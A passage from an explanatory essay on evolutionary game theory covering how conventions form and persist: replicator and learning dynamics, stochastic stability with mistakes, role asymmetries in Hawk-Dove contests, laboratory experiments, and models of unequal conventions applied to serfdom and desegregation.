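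Schlag's derivation assumes that everyone uses the same rule, that each person observes one other person drawn at random, and that the population is large. It also covers only a fixed number of rounds, and the more rounds there are, the larger the population must be for the equation to stay accurate. *Which one should I imitate?* changes the assumption about what people observe, and the best rule then leads to a related process from a broader family called aggregate monotone dynamics.

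### Learning from one's own rewards

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, derived the replicator equation from a psychological theory of learning in which agents don't copy each other. Two agents play a game repeatedly, and each has a probability of choosing each action. When an action earns a reward, the agent becomes more likely to choose it again. This version of the theory is called Cross learning.

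Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose an agent plays action 1 with probability $p$. When action 1 earns a reward $r$, the agent raises $p$ by $\alpha r(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. When action 2 earns $r$, the agent lowers $p$ by $\alpha rp$. Action 1 comes up with probability $p$ and action 2 with probability $1-p$, so the average change is

$$p\cdot\alpha u_1(1-p)-(1-p)\cdot\alpha u_2\,p=\alpha\,p(1-p)(u_1-u_2).$$

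This is the replicator equation with one agent's probability in place of a population share. Each agent's rewards depend on what the other does, so a pair of agents follows two linked equations, as *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) sets out. If both begin the stag hunt with the same probability of hunting stag, the two equations reduce to the single one above, and the tipping point is again 2/3.

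The agents in this model need even less information than Schlag's. They do not have to know the payoffs of the game, or even that they have a partner. But the result requires very small steps, so that luck averages out before it can shift behaviour much. With larger steps, a few lucky stag hunts early can carry a pair across the tipping point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) also states the theorem only for a fixed, finite stretch of time.

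*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes other reinforcement rules that lead to the same equation, so the equation does not depend on the details of Cross learning. It still requires that agents learn only from rewards. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reviews work by Leonardos and Piliouras, who report that different equilibria can become stable when agents also explore by deliberately trying actions that have done less well.

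### How a population gets stuck with a poor code

A population can also settle on a poor convention when everyone has the same interests. The best-studied cases are sender-receiver games, which Lewis introduced to explain how signals acquire meaning. The sender sees which of several events has happened and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and guesses the event. Both gain if the guess is right. Signals have no meaning beforehand, so any one-to-one match between events and signals works perfectly if senders and receivers both use it. There are six such codes for three events and three signals.

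Each perfect code is a strict equilibrium, and no other strategy in the game is an ESS. Karl Wärneryd concluded in 1993 that trial and error would lead a population to a perfect code. But he considered only pure strategies, and Pawlowitsch points out that a population in which different people use different codes amounts to a mixed strategy. When she included mixed strategies, she found ambiguous codes that are neutrally stable.

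Suppose a group has three calls, A, B and C, to warn of leopards, eagles and snakes. For a leopard, some members call A and others call B. For an eagle or a snake, everyone calls C. All listeners understand A and B as "leopard", but some take C to mean "eagle" and others "snake". If the three dangers are equally common, two in three warnings succeed. The group would do better if everyone used B only for eagles and understood it that way. But if one member alone starts calling B for eagles, every listener will think there is a leopard, whereas C would have worked with some of them. It also doesn't help a listener to start taking B to mean "eagle", because the others still use it for leopards.

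Pawlowitsch proved exactly how much ambiguity can survive. Several events can share a signal only if none of them also has another signal, and several signals can share an event only if none of them also stands for another event. An unused signal also cannot coexist with an event that listeners never infer from any signal, because a mutant could link the two without losing anything. If members of the group happened to stop using B, and listeners all came to interpret C as "eagle", a newcomer could begin calling B for snakes and lose nothing. Two-step invasions of this kind make neutral stability weaker than it looks, but they require drift, which the replicator dynamics leave out.

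Because sender and receiver always earn the same, average payoffs never fall in these games, unlike in the stag hunt. They rise until the population stops changing, which may happen at a local peak. Fox and Shamma, in *Language Evolution in Finite Populations*, note that a real portion of all possible starting states lead to inefficient codes, so getting stuck does not require an unlikely coincidence. Their model adds rare random changes of language in a finite population, and these eventually lead to a perfect code. Pawlowitsch's analysis assumes that all events are equally common and important and that all signals take the same effort to send, which is true of few real vocabularies.

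### Best replies and small samples

Agents who know the current population state don't need to copy anyone. Under the *best-response dynamics*, a few agents at a time reconsider and choose whatever earns most against the current population. The share of stag hunters moves towards 1 when it is above 2/3 and towards 0 when it is below, so the basins are the same as under the replicator dynamics. The main difference is that agents can take up an action nobody is using, so in the all-cooperate population the first agent to reconsider would defect.

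Many other rules lead to the same basins. In a coordination game, almost every population ends up at one of the two conventions under any rule that makes an action spread exactly when it earns more than the alternative, according to a result cited in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2023). Economists have therefore tended to dismiss the mixed equilibrium as a prediction.

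Arigapudi and colleagues show that this can be a mistake when people learn from samples. In their model, agents leave the population at a steady rate. Each newcomer observes the actions of $k$ randomly chosen people and then always plays the best reply to that sample. If $w(x)$ is the share of newcomers who choose action 1, the population follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=w(x)-x.$$

In the stag hunt, a newcomer who observes two people will hunt stag only if both of them do. If a share $x$ of the population hunts stag, the chance that a newcomer does so is therefore $w(x)=x^2$. This is less than $x$ at every share between 0 and 1, so even a population in which 99% hunt stag will end up hunting hare. With samples of four, a newcomer needs to see at least three stag hunters, and the population moves toward all-Stag if the share hunting stag starts above about 77%. As samples become very large, this boundary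 approaches 2/3. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that when everyone has the same sample size, and it is larger than one, no divided state is stable.

The outcome changes when sample sizes differ. Suppose that 55% of newcomers observe two people, while the other 45% observe so many that they know the true share almost exactly. Above 2/3, all the well-informed newcomers hunt stag, so

$$w(x)=0.55\,x^2+0.45.$$

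$w$ equals $x$ at $x=9/11$, or about 82%. At 90%, $w$ is slightly below 0.9, so the share falls. At 75%, $w$ is slightly above 0.75, so the share rises. The population therefore settles at 82% stag hunters, and about 30% of pairs fail to match. All-Stag is no longer stable, because a few hare hunters are enough to move the population down to 82%. All-Hare is still stable, and every population that starts with less than 2/3 stag hunters moves to it.

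This divided state is not an equilibrium, because Stag earns about 3.3 there and Hare about 2.8. The hare hunters are the third of the poorly informed newcomers who happened to see at least one hare hunter, and they are making a mistake. The division lasts because new people keep arriving and making the same mistake. This state fits the definition of a convention even less well than a mixed equilibrium does, because the hare hunters act on a false belief about what others do.

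Miscoordination can be much more common when two groups prefer different conventions. In one of the paper's examples, each group values its favourite 20 times as much as the alternative, and half of each group observe three people while the other half observe 1,000. In the stable state, 65% of pairs fail to coordinate.

Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that housing and used-car markets work this way, because professionals there deal with people who buy or sell once or twice in their lives. They cite Larsen's study of wholesale used-car auctions, in which about 35% of negotiations failed when the highest bid was below the seller's reserve price. The figure is consistent with their model but does not show that unequal samples caused the failures. An experiment could test this directly, roughly as the paper proposes, by showing some players how the whole population behaved and others only what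 their own partner did.

### What the equation leaves out

The replicator dynamics describe how existing practices spread or decline, but not where new ones come from. If everyone in a country drives on the left, there is nobody driving on the right to copy, so an action that has died out never comes back. The equation also cannot explain the starting shares. It can show that a group of hunters will end up hunting stag if 70% of them start that way, but the 70% has to be explained by history or another theory.

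The equation also assumes an infinite population, which matters most near a tipping point. Suppose that 66 of 100 hunters hunt stag and all of them use Schlag's rule. In each round, about five switch from stag to hare and about five switch the other way. On average, the stag hunters lose only about a tenth of a hunter per round, so luck can easily take the group past the tipping point of 2/3. With a million hunters and the same shares, they lose about 1,100 per round on average, while luck typically shifts the result by only about 300, so the decline is close to certain. In a small group, chance or a few mistakes can therefore undo a convention that the equation treats as permanent.

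## Which convention lasts when agents sometimes make mistakes

If agents always chose the best reply, a population would stay permanently at the first convention it reached. If they occasionally choose something else, by mistake or to experiment, no convention is permanent. Eventually enough agents deviate at the same time to move the population into the other basin of attraction, and later deviations move it back. The starting point matters less and less over time, and the question becomes how much time the population spends at each convention.

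To determine which convention lasts, Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the idea of stochastic stability in 1990. A state is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become very rare. In 1993, two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica* used this idea to rank conventions: *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions*, by Young.

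### Counting mistakes in the stag hunt

In a simple version of the model by Mailath and colleagues, each agent picks one action per period and plays it against everyone else. The agent chooses the best reply to the others' actions in the previous period, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it does the opposite. Mistakes are independent and equally likely in every state.

When 30 agents play the stag hunt, it takes ten mistakes to leave Stag. Two thirds of the other 29 is 19.3, so an agent hunts stag only if at least 20 others did so in the last period. If everyone is hunting stag and nine err, the 21 who still hunt stag have each seen 20 others do so, and they continue. The nine who erred have seen 21, so they return to stag. If ten err, the 20 who still hunt stag have each seen only 19 others do so, and they stop. The ten who erred have seen 20 and return to stag, but ten stag hunters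 are too few, and one period later nobody hunts stag.

By the same arithmetic, it takes 21 to leave Hare, though 20 can be enough if agents revise one at a time. These counts are roughly the invasion barriers of 1/3 and 2/3 multiplied by the number of agents.

Ten independent mistakes in one period have a probability of the order of $\varepsilon^{10}$, and 21 have a probability of the order of $\varepsilon^{21}$, so the ratio of the time spent at Stag to the time spent at Hare is of the order of $\varepsilon^{11}$. With a mistake rate of 5%, the population leaves Stag about once in 860,000 periods and Hare about once in $2\times10^{20}$, so it spends about one period in 260 trillion at Stag. Halving the mistake rate divides that share by roughly 2,000. As the mistake rate approaches zero, the share of time spent hunting hare approaches one, so all-Hare is the only stochastically stable state.

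In any two-action coordination game with a large population, the convention with the wider basin lasts. This convention is *risk-dominant*, meaning that its action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Against such a partner, Hare earns 2.5 and Stag earns 2. Stag is *payoff-dominant*, since all-Stag gives everyone the most, but this does not affect the count, which depends only on the gains $g_1$ and $g_2$. If every agent earned 10 more whenever its partner hunted stag, each would earn 14 under all-Stag and only 2 under all-Hare, but the population would still settle on Hare. Raising only the reward for a joint stag hunt from 4 to more than 5 would reverse the outcome, because $g_1$ would then exceed $g_2$.

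On the road, the two gains are equal, so a population would spend half its time on each side in the long run.

### Learning from a sample of the past

The agents in Young's model look further back. Each of the game's two roles has its own class of players. Before moving, a player sees a random sample of $k$ of the last $m$ games and chooses the best reply to what the other side did in them. Bokrantz (2010) explains the model with the stag hunt used here in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*.

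The samples have to be incomplete. When two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, both gain only if exactly one of them yields. If both saw the whole record and had always made the same choice as each other, they would keep reasoning identically and never coordinate. Random samples give them different evidence, so they eventually make different choices.

With samples of ten, a player hunts stag after seeing at least seven stag hunters. Suppose everyone has been hunting stag and players on one side then make four mistakes. Players on the other side whose samples include all four will hunt hare, their choices enter the record, and a run of such samples can move the whole population to Hare. Moving from Hare to Stag takes seven mistakes, so Hare is again the convention that lasts. The mistakes do not have to happen at the same time, since each stays in the record for $m$ games, and the number needed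 depends on the sample size, not the population size.

The sampling procedure affects which convention lasts. In a variant by Sjaak Hurkens, the same past game can appear several times in one sample. Bokrantz explains that a single mistake can then be enough to overturn either convention, and that the population spends a positive share of its time in each.

The rule that the risk-dominant convention lasts also does not hold for all games. With more than two conventions, the route between two of them that requires the fewest mistakes may pass through a third. For each convention, Young's method adds up the fewest mistakes needed to bring the population to it from all the others, then selects the convention with the lowest total.

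### How long the wait is

A population may take so long to reach its long-run pattern that the pattern doesn't matter. If the 30 hunters meet once a day, err 5% of the time and begin at Stag, they can expect to hunt stag for more than 2,300 years. With 300 hunters, leaving Stag takes 100 simultaneous mistakes, which would happen about once in $10^{53}$ days. The universe is less than $10^{13}$ days old. In practice, the starting point would decide the outcome in such a population.

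Waits can be much shorter when agents meet only their neighbours. Oechssler (1993), in *Competition Among Conventions*, cites Glenn Ellison's finding that this happens when agents are spread around a circle. Suppose the 30 hunters stand in a ring and each hunts separately with each of his two neighbours. A hunter with one stag-hunting and one hare-hunting neighbour earns 4 in total by hunting stag and 5 by hunting hare, so one hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make a stag hunter switch to hare.

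If two adjacent hunters hunt hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue. The hunters beside them switch in the next period, then the next pair, and after 14 periods everyone hunts hare. With a 5% mistake rate, some adjacent pair errs about once every 15 periods, and more often in a larger ring. A group of stag hunters in an all-Hare ring shrinks from its edges. The population reaches the same convention as before, but within dozens of periods.

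Mäs and Helbing (2020) tested cascades of this kind in the laboratory in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*. In their basic set-up, 20 people sit in a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. Everyone chooses red or blue and earns 1 for each linked neighbour who chooses the same colour. Every second person gets a bonus of 1 for choosing red, and the others get the same bonus for choosing blue.

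If everyone starts with the colour that brings them a bonus of 1, each person matches two of their four neighbours and earns 3. Switching would earn only 2, so nobody has a reason to change. But if the two blue players on either side of a red player choose red by mistake, the next blue player in each direction has three red neighbours and switches too. Four rounds later the whole ring is red. With a bonus of 3, the mistake does not spread.

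In the experiments, 96% of decisions were best replies, but a model in which everyone always chose the best reply failed to predict what the groups ended up doing. With random mistakes added, the model's predictions were much better, and it correctly identified when mistakes mattered. A second experiment supported the hypothesis that deviations that follow a pattern can lead a group to a quite different outcome than random deviations would.

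### When mistakes depend on the situation

Both of the 1993 models assume that people err as readily at one convention as at the other. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed how much the models' results depend on this assumption. If mistakes are really experiments, people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to make them, while people at a poorer convention have more.

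In their example, everyone earns 8 at one convention and 6 at the other, and the poorer convention lasts when mistake rates are equal. If the mistake rate is instead $\varepsilon$ in the basin of the poorer convention and $\varepsilon^a$ in the basin of the richer one, the richer convention lasts in a large population once $a$ exceeds 3/2. For the 30 stag hunters, the probability of leaving Stag is then of order $\varepsilon^{10a}$, while that of leaving Hare is still of order $\varepsilon^{21}$, so Stag lasts if $a$ exceeds 2.1.

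Without mistakes, a population could rest at any of its conventions, so a prediction could assign any probabilities to them. Bergin and Lipman also proved that for every such prediction, there are mistake rates that select it as the rates shrink to zero. Assuming that mistakes are rare therefore rules out none of these predictions unless a theory also restricts how the rates differ between states.

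The original result still holds if the mistake rates stay in fixed proportion as they shrink toward zero. Even if hunters err only a hundredth as often at Stag as at Hare, the limit is still all-Hare. But this limit is not a reliable guide to real populations, because real mistake rates are not close to zero. If the 30 hunters err 5% of the time at Hare and 0.05% of the time at Stag, Stag typically lasts more than 100,000 times as long as Hare. With the same ratio between the rates, Hare lasts longer only when they fall below about 1.6% at Hare and 0.016% at Stag.

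Ille, in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, assumes instead that people take more care when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. A lone mistake loses a player 1 at all-Stag and 2 at all-Hare, so mistakes are rarer at Hare and its advantage grows. Ille finds that in symmetric games like this one, the same convention lasts as when mistake rates are equal.

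But he doubts that mistakes ever become rare where they do almost no harm. If the two basins are about the same size, a population can keep fluctuating around a divided state and never form a convention.

### Copying success and moving away

The outcome also depends on how agents choose when they are not making mistakes. In the ring of 30 hunters, each might instead copy whoever earned the most last period among himself and the two nearest hunters on each side. A stag hunter between two other stag hunters earns 8, and a hare hunter can earn at most 6. If three adjacent hunters in an all-Hare ring try stag by mistake, the middle one earns 8, the two hunters on each side copy him, and stag hunting spreads around the ring.

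Leaving Stag takes at least ten mistakes, because no three adjacent stag hunters can remain. Three mistakes are enough to leave Hare, so Stag, the payoff-dominant convention, now lasts. This result depends on how far hunters can see. If each hunter could observe only the two people he hunts with, a hare hunter at the edge of the group would see that he earned 5 and the stag hunter beside him earned 4, and stag hunting would spread no further.

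In Oechssler's model, people reach the efficient convention without any mistakes, by moving between towns. Each town starts with its own convention, and people play only within their town. Occasionally, a person gets the chance to change both town and action. A hunter in the Hare town earns 2 and could earn 4 by moving to the Stag town and hunting stag, so he moves, and eventually everyone hunts stag. This works only if some town already has the better convention at the start.

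Oechssler also questions whether risk dominance is the right standard for repeated interactions. Strangers who play once cannot be sure of each other, which makes the safer action attractive. Once a convention is in place, people expect each other to follow it, so the efficient action is less risky. This is a fair objection to risk dominance as advice to a player, but the evolutionary models use it differently. Their hunters at all-Stag abandon Stag because ten others happened to make mistakes, not because they fear being let down.

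### Mixing behavioural rules

People in a real population are unlikely to all follow the same rule, and Newton worked out when a mixture of rules still selects the same convention. His condition compares mirror-image situations. For example, a hare hunter faces 20 hare hunters and 9 stag hunters, while a stag hunter faces 20 stag hunters and 9 hare hunters. The hare hunter would lose about 1.07 per game by switching, and the stag hunter only about 0.07. A rule is *asymmetric* towards Hare if, as mistakes become rare, the hare hunter is never more likely to switch than the stag hunter in any such pair of situations. This must also hold when the stag hunter faces more hare hunters than in the mirror image.

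Equally likely mistakes meet this condition, because a switch in either direction takes one mistake. Mistakes that become less likely the more payoff they lose also meet it. Marcin Peski proved in 2010 that if the process as a whole has this asymmetry, the favoured convention is stochastically stable. He used this to show that the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any network of interactions, though on some networks other states may also be stochastically stable.

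Newton proved that the asymmetry still holds when rules are combined. One agent can alternate between two rules, different agents can follow different rules, and they can revise together or in turn. As long as every rule favours the same convention, that convention remains stochastically stable. A modeller can therefore check one agent at a time without counting the mistakes along every path.

This result answers part of Bergin and Lipman's criticism by identifying a large class of mistakes that do not change which convention is selected. It does not cover hunters who become much more careful when everyone hunts stag, because their rule fails the test. It also does not cover populations in which some agents follow rules that favour Hare and others, like the imitators on the ring, follow rules that favour Stag. Newton's conditions for different rules include payoff dominance as well as risk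 dominance, so the convention his theorem supports depends on which rules people follow.

### How people err in the laboratory

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, recruited 240 students in Hong Kong for 12 sessions, each with 20 people and 200 rounds. In each round, each person chose one action, *a* or *b*, to play against all 19 others. Everyone gained by matching the others, but group A earned more from matching on *a* and group B earned more from matching on *b*. Between rounds, participants saw how many people had chosen each action and their own earnings.

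More than 92% of choices were best replies to the previous round. The other choices, or deviations, were enough to move the groups between basins of attraction at least 5 times in every session, and 27 times in the most volatile one. Deviations became less common as a session went on, but they did not appear to be independent mistakes. People deviated about half the time if they had just deviated, compared with 3 or 4% of the time after a best reply.

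People also deviated more when the prevailing action was the one their group liked less. In the first of the three games, when *a* was the best reply, members of group B deviated 21% of the time and members of group A 2%. Some participants said afterwards that they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current state.

Deliberate deviations weaken the case for counting mistakes in the usual way. The formula $\varepsilon^{10}$ treats ten deviations as independent accidents, each with probability $\varepsilon$. If people who dislike a convention keep deviating in the hope that others will join them, ten of them are much more likely to deviate at the same time. Repeated deviation alone does not prove this motive, because a few stubborn participants would produce the same pattern.

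*A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) examined a similar game on networks and found that 96% of decisions were best replies. Deviations were less frequent when their payoff was further below that of the best reply. Some individuals deviated more than others, but there was little sign that deviations clustered in time. Lim and Neary instead found that people deviated less when the best reply had a higher payoff, and that the payoff from deviating made no difference.

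These findings have opposite implications for a stag hunt. If people err less when they are earning more, mistakes will be rarer at Stag, where everyone earns 4 instead of 2. This could help the payoff-dominant convention last, as Bergin and Lipman suggested. But mistakes will be rarer at Hare if people err less when a mistake would lower their payoff more, and that would reinforce the risk-dominant convention.

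The evidence for the first is weaker, because the effect of the best reply's payoff was clear in only one of Lim and Neary's three games when each game was analysed as a whole. They argue that their design was better suited to detecting the role of payoffs because it had 80 possible payoff levels, whereas half of the treatments in Mäs and Nax's experiment had only six. Neither experiment used a stag hunt, so applying the results to stag hunts is an extrapolation.

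Experiments have also produced different results about which convention people reach. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups play a game in which everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group. According to Lim and Neary's summary, groups above a certain size consistently ended up at the poorer, risk-dominant equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, by contrast, experienced participants coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it was not risk-dominant. Participants' reactions to departures from an established equilibrium also cast doubt on the idea that mistakes favour the risk-dominant one.

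## Visible roles and groups: how a label settles who does what

Animals that play Hawk-Dove and cannot tell their positions apart end up at a mixture in which one in three escalates, and they earn 2/3 on average. Most real opponents differ in some way that both can see, such as which arrived first or which is larger. The game changes once behaviour can depend on such a difference.

### Owner and intruder

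*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) models animals that are sometimes the owner of a territory and sometimes an intruder, so a strategy specifies what to do in each role. Suppose everyone escalates as owner and displays as intruder. With the earlier payoffs (a resource worth 2 and an injury that subtracts 6), owners earn 2 and intruders 0. An owner who displayed instead would earn 1, and an intruder who escalated would earn −2. Any deviation lowers an animal's payoff, so the strategy is a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS. Animals that are owners half the time earn 1 on average, which is more than they earn under the mixture, because nobody gets hurt.

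The opposite plan, escalating as intruder and displaying as owner, passes the same test with the same numbers. Two animals that share either plan earn 1 each on average. Two animals with opposite plans either both escalate or both display, depending on which is the owner, and they earn −1/2 each on average. An animal therefore gains 1.5 on average by matching its opponent's plan, so the choice between plans is a coordination game with a tipping point at 1/2, as in the road example.

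The mixture is no longer stable once roles are visible. In a population that escalates one time in three regardless of role, a few animals that follow the owner plan earn 2/3 against the mixture, the same as everyone else. But they earn 1 against each other, while the mixture earns 1/3 against them, so they spread.

Selten (1988), in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, a reprint of a 1980 paper, proved the general result that no mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable if two opponents always have different roles, even when animals have incomplete information about the opponent's role. Geritz (2011) gives a short proof in his lecture notes that an evolutionarily stable strategy in such conflicts must be a strict equilibrium.

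Suppose owners escalate only some of the time. Escalating and displaying must then earn an owner the same, or she would do better to stick to one of them. A mutant who always escalates as an owner, but otherwise behaves like everyone else, therefore earns exactly what the others earn in both roles. This holds however common such mutants become, because an owner never meets another owner. Selection therefore doesn't remove them, as it would in a population without roles, where animals that escalate too often do badly when they meet each other.

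Roles do not guarantee a convention. Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, analyze Richard Dawkins's example of birds whose females may insist on a long courtship and whose males may desert. If females insist, males do best to be faithful. If males are faithful, females do best to skip the courtship. Males then do best to desert, and females do best to insist again. No pair of actions is stable, and a mixed strategy cannot be an ESS in this game, so the game has no ESS.

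### Two groups moving apart

When each individual belongs permanently to one of two groups and meets only members of the other, the population state needs two numbers. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the shares of Hawks in the two groups. With the same payoffs as before, the replicator equations are

$$\frac{ds_1}{dt}=s_1(1-s_1)(1-3s_2),\qquad \frac{ds_2}{dt}=s_2(1-s_2)(1-3s_1).$$

Each group responds to the other group's behaviour instead of its own. If 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 are Hawks, escalating is the better strategy in group 1, whose opponents escalate less than a third of the time, but not in group 2. Group 1 becomes more hawkish and group 2 less so, which strengthens both tendencies.

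The mixture is now a saddle, a resting point that attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others. Near it, the average of the two groups' Hawk shares returns to one third, but the difference between them roughly doubles with each unit of time. The groups reach the mixture only if their shares are exactly equal. Otherwise, the group that starts with the larger share of Hawks ends up all Hawk and the other all Dove. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues find that when individuals alternate between the roles of owner and intruder, almost all starting states lead to the same two outcomes.

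### A test in the laboratory

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested both predictions on the same people. They ran eight sessions at the University of California, Santa Cruz, seven with 12 students and one with 10. A Hawk earned 15 against a Dove and nothing against another Hawk, while a Dove earned 3 against a Hawk and 9 against another Dove. With these payoffs, the mixed equilibrium is two thirds Hawks. Each session had 20 two-minute periods, and participants could switch actions at any time and see their payoffs change immediately.

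In half of the periods, each person played against everyone else in the room. In the other half, the computer divided the room into two fixed groups, and each person played only against the other group. Participants knew that both arrangements existed, but nobody told them which one was in use, and the screen looked the same in both.

| End of a period | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
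| Difference in Hawk share between the two groups | 23 percentage points | about 60 percentage points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 55% | 77% |

With one population, the share of Hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed there. The 23-point difference is about what chance alone would produce in groups of six. With two populations, one group became mostly Hawks and the other mostly Doves, though on average one to two people in the dovish group still played Hawk and one in the hawkish group still played Dove. The groups separated even though this left the dovish group earning far less. At the predicted endpoint, Hawks earn five times as much as Doves.

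The results fit the replicator equation itself less well. The computer assigned everyone a random action at the start of each period. These starting actions affected which group ended up hawkish if they put one group above two thirds Hawks and the other below. When such a start favoured the previous period's outcome, that outcome recurred about 90% of the time, and when it favoured the opposite outcome, the two were about equally likely. Other random starts had no detectable effect, although the replicator equation predicts that the initially more hawkish group will end up hawkish in those cases too. So the data support the broader assumption that better-paid actions spread. That assumption predicts the outcome only when the groups start on opposite sides of two thirds Hawks.

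The number of rounds also mattered. In an earlier experiment by Friedman, with only 10 to 16 rounds of each game, two-population play stayed near the mixture in 81% of cases and came within one player of the predicted division in only 14%. Participants in the 2011 experiment could not see who was in which group, so its results show that the pattern of meetings can separate two groups without anyone recognising a label. The experiment did not test whether people would act on a visible label.

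### Property, and whether animals have it

Sugden's rule of property is the owner plan applied to people. It works without a court, even when owners are no stronger than intruders and don't value the property more. But the opposite rule is rare, and it should be about as common if possession were purely arbitrary.

One reason is that possession usually matters to the contestants. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that an owner may have explored the territory and built a nest there, and so has more to lose. They distinguish a "common-sense" ESS, in which the animal with more to gain or the better fighter wins, from a "paradoxical" one, in which that animal gives way. In their model of contests won by the animal that persists longer, both can be stable, but a population that starts by ignoring the difference between contestants evolves only towards the common-sense one.

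If owners have a large enough advantage in fights, the paradoxical convention, in which owners give way to intruders, is no longer stable. In the model of Gaunersdorfer and colleagues, it is stable only if an owner who fights back against an escalating intruder does worse on average than one who gives way. With a resource worth 2 and an injury that subtracts 6 from the payoff, this holds as long as owners win fewer than three fights in four. Possession is also insecure under this convention, since every successful intruder becomes an owner who must give way to the next arrival.

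The best-known field evidence for an arbitrary ownership convention comes from the speckled wood butterfly, whose males compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. Nick Davies reported in 1978 that the resident always won, and that when he removed a resident and let another male settle, the newcomer beat the original owner. Stutt and Willmer later argued that residents win because the sun has warmed them, so they fly better. If so, strength settles the contests and possession is only a sign of it. Biologists usually illustrate the paradoxical rule with a Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*. When one flees into another's hiding place, the occupant runs out and looks for a new one.

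There is also Grafen's theoretical objection that animals will not respect a rule that always makes them lose if they must win contests to breed. In Hawk-Dove, an intruder yields because the harm from an injury, $c$, exceeds the value of the territory, $v$. But an injury does harm by reducing an animal's chances of breeding later, and an animal that will never own a territory if it keeps yielding has little chance of breeding anyway. Once $c$ falls below $v$ for such an animal, it should fight. Ownership can therefore settle contests more easily when intruders have a good chance of becoming owners later.

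In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein add that either convention is stable only if the favoured animal would do enough damage when challenged. Where everyone respects the convention, challenges do not normally occur, so selection does little to maintain the willingness to fight. That willingness could be lost through drift, much as Mice can accumulate among Retaliators.

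### Labels that last a lifetime

An animal that is sometimes owner and sometimes intruder gets each payoff some of the time. If the label is permanent, as sex or skin colour usually is, the same convention always gives 2 to one group and 0 to the other.

Young, Epstein and Axtell (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, showed how such a division can arise by accident. Two agents divide a pie by each naming a demand. In the version in CoMSES, an online library of models, the possible demands are 30, 50 and 70%. If the demands total 100% or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Agents respond to what they remember of earlier opponents' behavior. Each agent also carries a visible tag that doesn't affect payoffs.

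If the tags are blue and green, there are three strict conventions between the two groups: an equal split, 70 for blue and 30 for green, and the reverse. A green agent may by chance have recently met several blue agents who demanded 70, while the others demanded 50. If more than 40% of the blue agents it met demanded 70, asking for 50 would earn it less than 30 on average, so 30 is the safer demand. A blue agent who has seen more than five in seven greens ask for 30 does best to demand 70. Each group's response gives the other more reason to continue. Young and colleagues emphasise that these expectations can last a long time even though they began with random events and have no other justification.

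The groups in this model are identical in ability, preferences and bargaining position. They can end up unequal merely because people can tell them apart and learn separately how to treat each one. Cailin O'Connor and other philosophers have used models of this kind to explain how unequal treatment can persist among people who endorse equality. The models show that inequality can arise without prejudice or differences in ability, but they cannot show how much of any actual inequality arose this way.

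### When mistakes serve an interest

Whether an unequal convention lasts depends on who deviates from it. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) studies a rich and a poor group whose members meet in pairs and earn nothing unless both follow the same contract. Suppose the equal contract gives each side 4, for a total of 8, while the unequal one gives the rich 5 and the poor 2, for a total of only 7. The table shows what share of one group must deviate at once before members of the other group do better by switching.

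| Who deviates | To end the unequal contract | To end the equal contract |
|---|---|---|
| The poor | 5/9 of the poor | 4/9 of the poor |
| The rich | 1/3 of the rich | 2/3 of the rich |

If deviations are blind mistakes and the groups are equally large, the equal contract lasts because more mistakes are needed to end it. But the unequal contract then ends most easily when a third of the rich accidentally offer better terms, and the equal one is most likely to end because the poor mistakenly ask for less. Hwang and colleagues find this implausible, so they assume instead that people mostly deviate towards the contract that favours their own group. This fits Lim and Neary's finding that participants deviated far more often from the convention they liked less.

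If people deviate only in their own group's interest, the unequal contract ends when 5/9 of the poor deviate at once, and the equal contract ends when 2/3 of the rich do. With 90 rich people and 180 poor, that means about 100 poor people in the first case but only about 60 rich people in the second, so the unequal contract lasts. With these payoffs, it lasts whenever the poor outnumber the rich by more than 1.2 to 1. This happens because independent deviations are less likely to involve a given fraction of a large group than of a small one, not because people free-ride.

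This can happen even when deviations are not entirely self-interested. If people deviate in their group's favour with probability $\varepsilon$ and against it with probability $\varepsilon^{\iota}$, the unequal contract lasts in this example once $\iota$ exceeds 2. Unequal information can have the same effect as unequal numbers. If each rich person observes many of the poor, while each poor person observes only a few of the rich, a few rich people who deviate can change what the poor do, but a few poor people who deviate cannot change what the rich do.

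Hwang and colleagues apply the model to the end of serfdom in England, which disappeared between about 1350 and 1450 although no law repealed it. The Black Death had killed up to half the population in some areas, leaving fewer peasants per lord. In the manor of Holywell-cum-Needingworth, individuals refused to perform labour services 191 times between 1353 and 1403, up from 21 between 1288 and 1339. In the American South, more than 100 cities desegregated lunch counters within a year of the first sit-in in 1960, before federal law required it. Even within towns, some hotels admitted black guests while motels did not, or the reverse.

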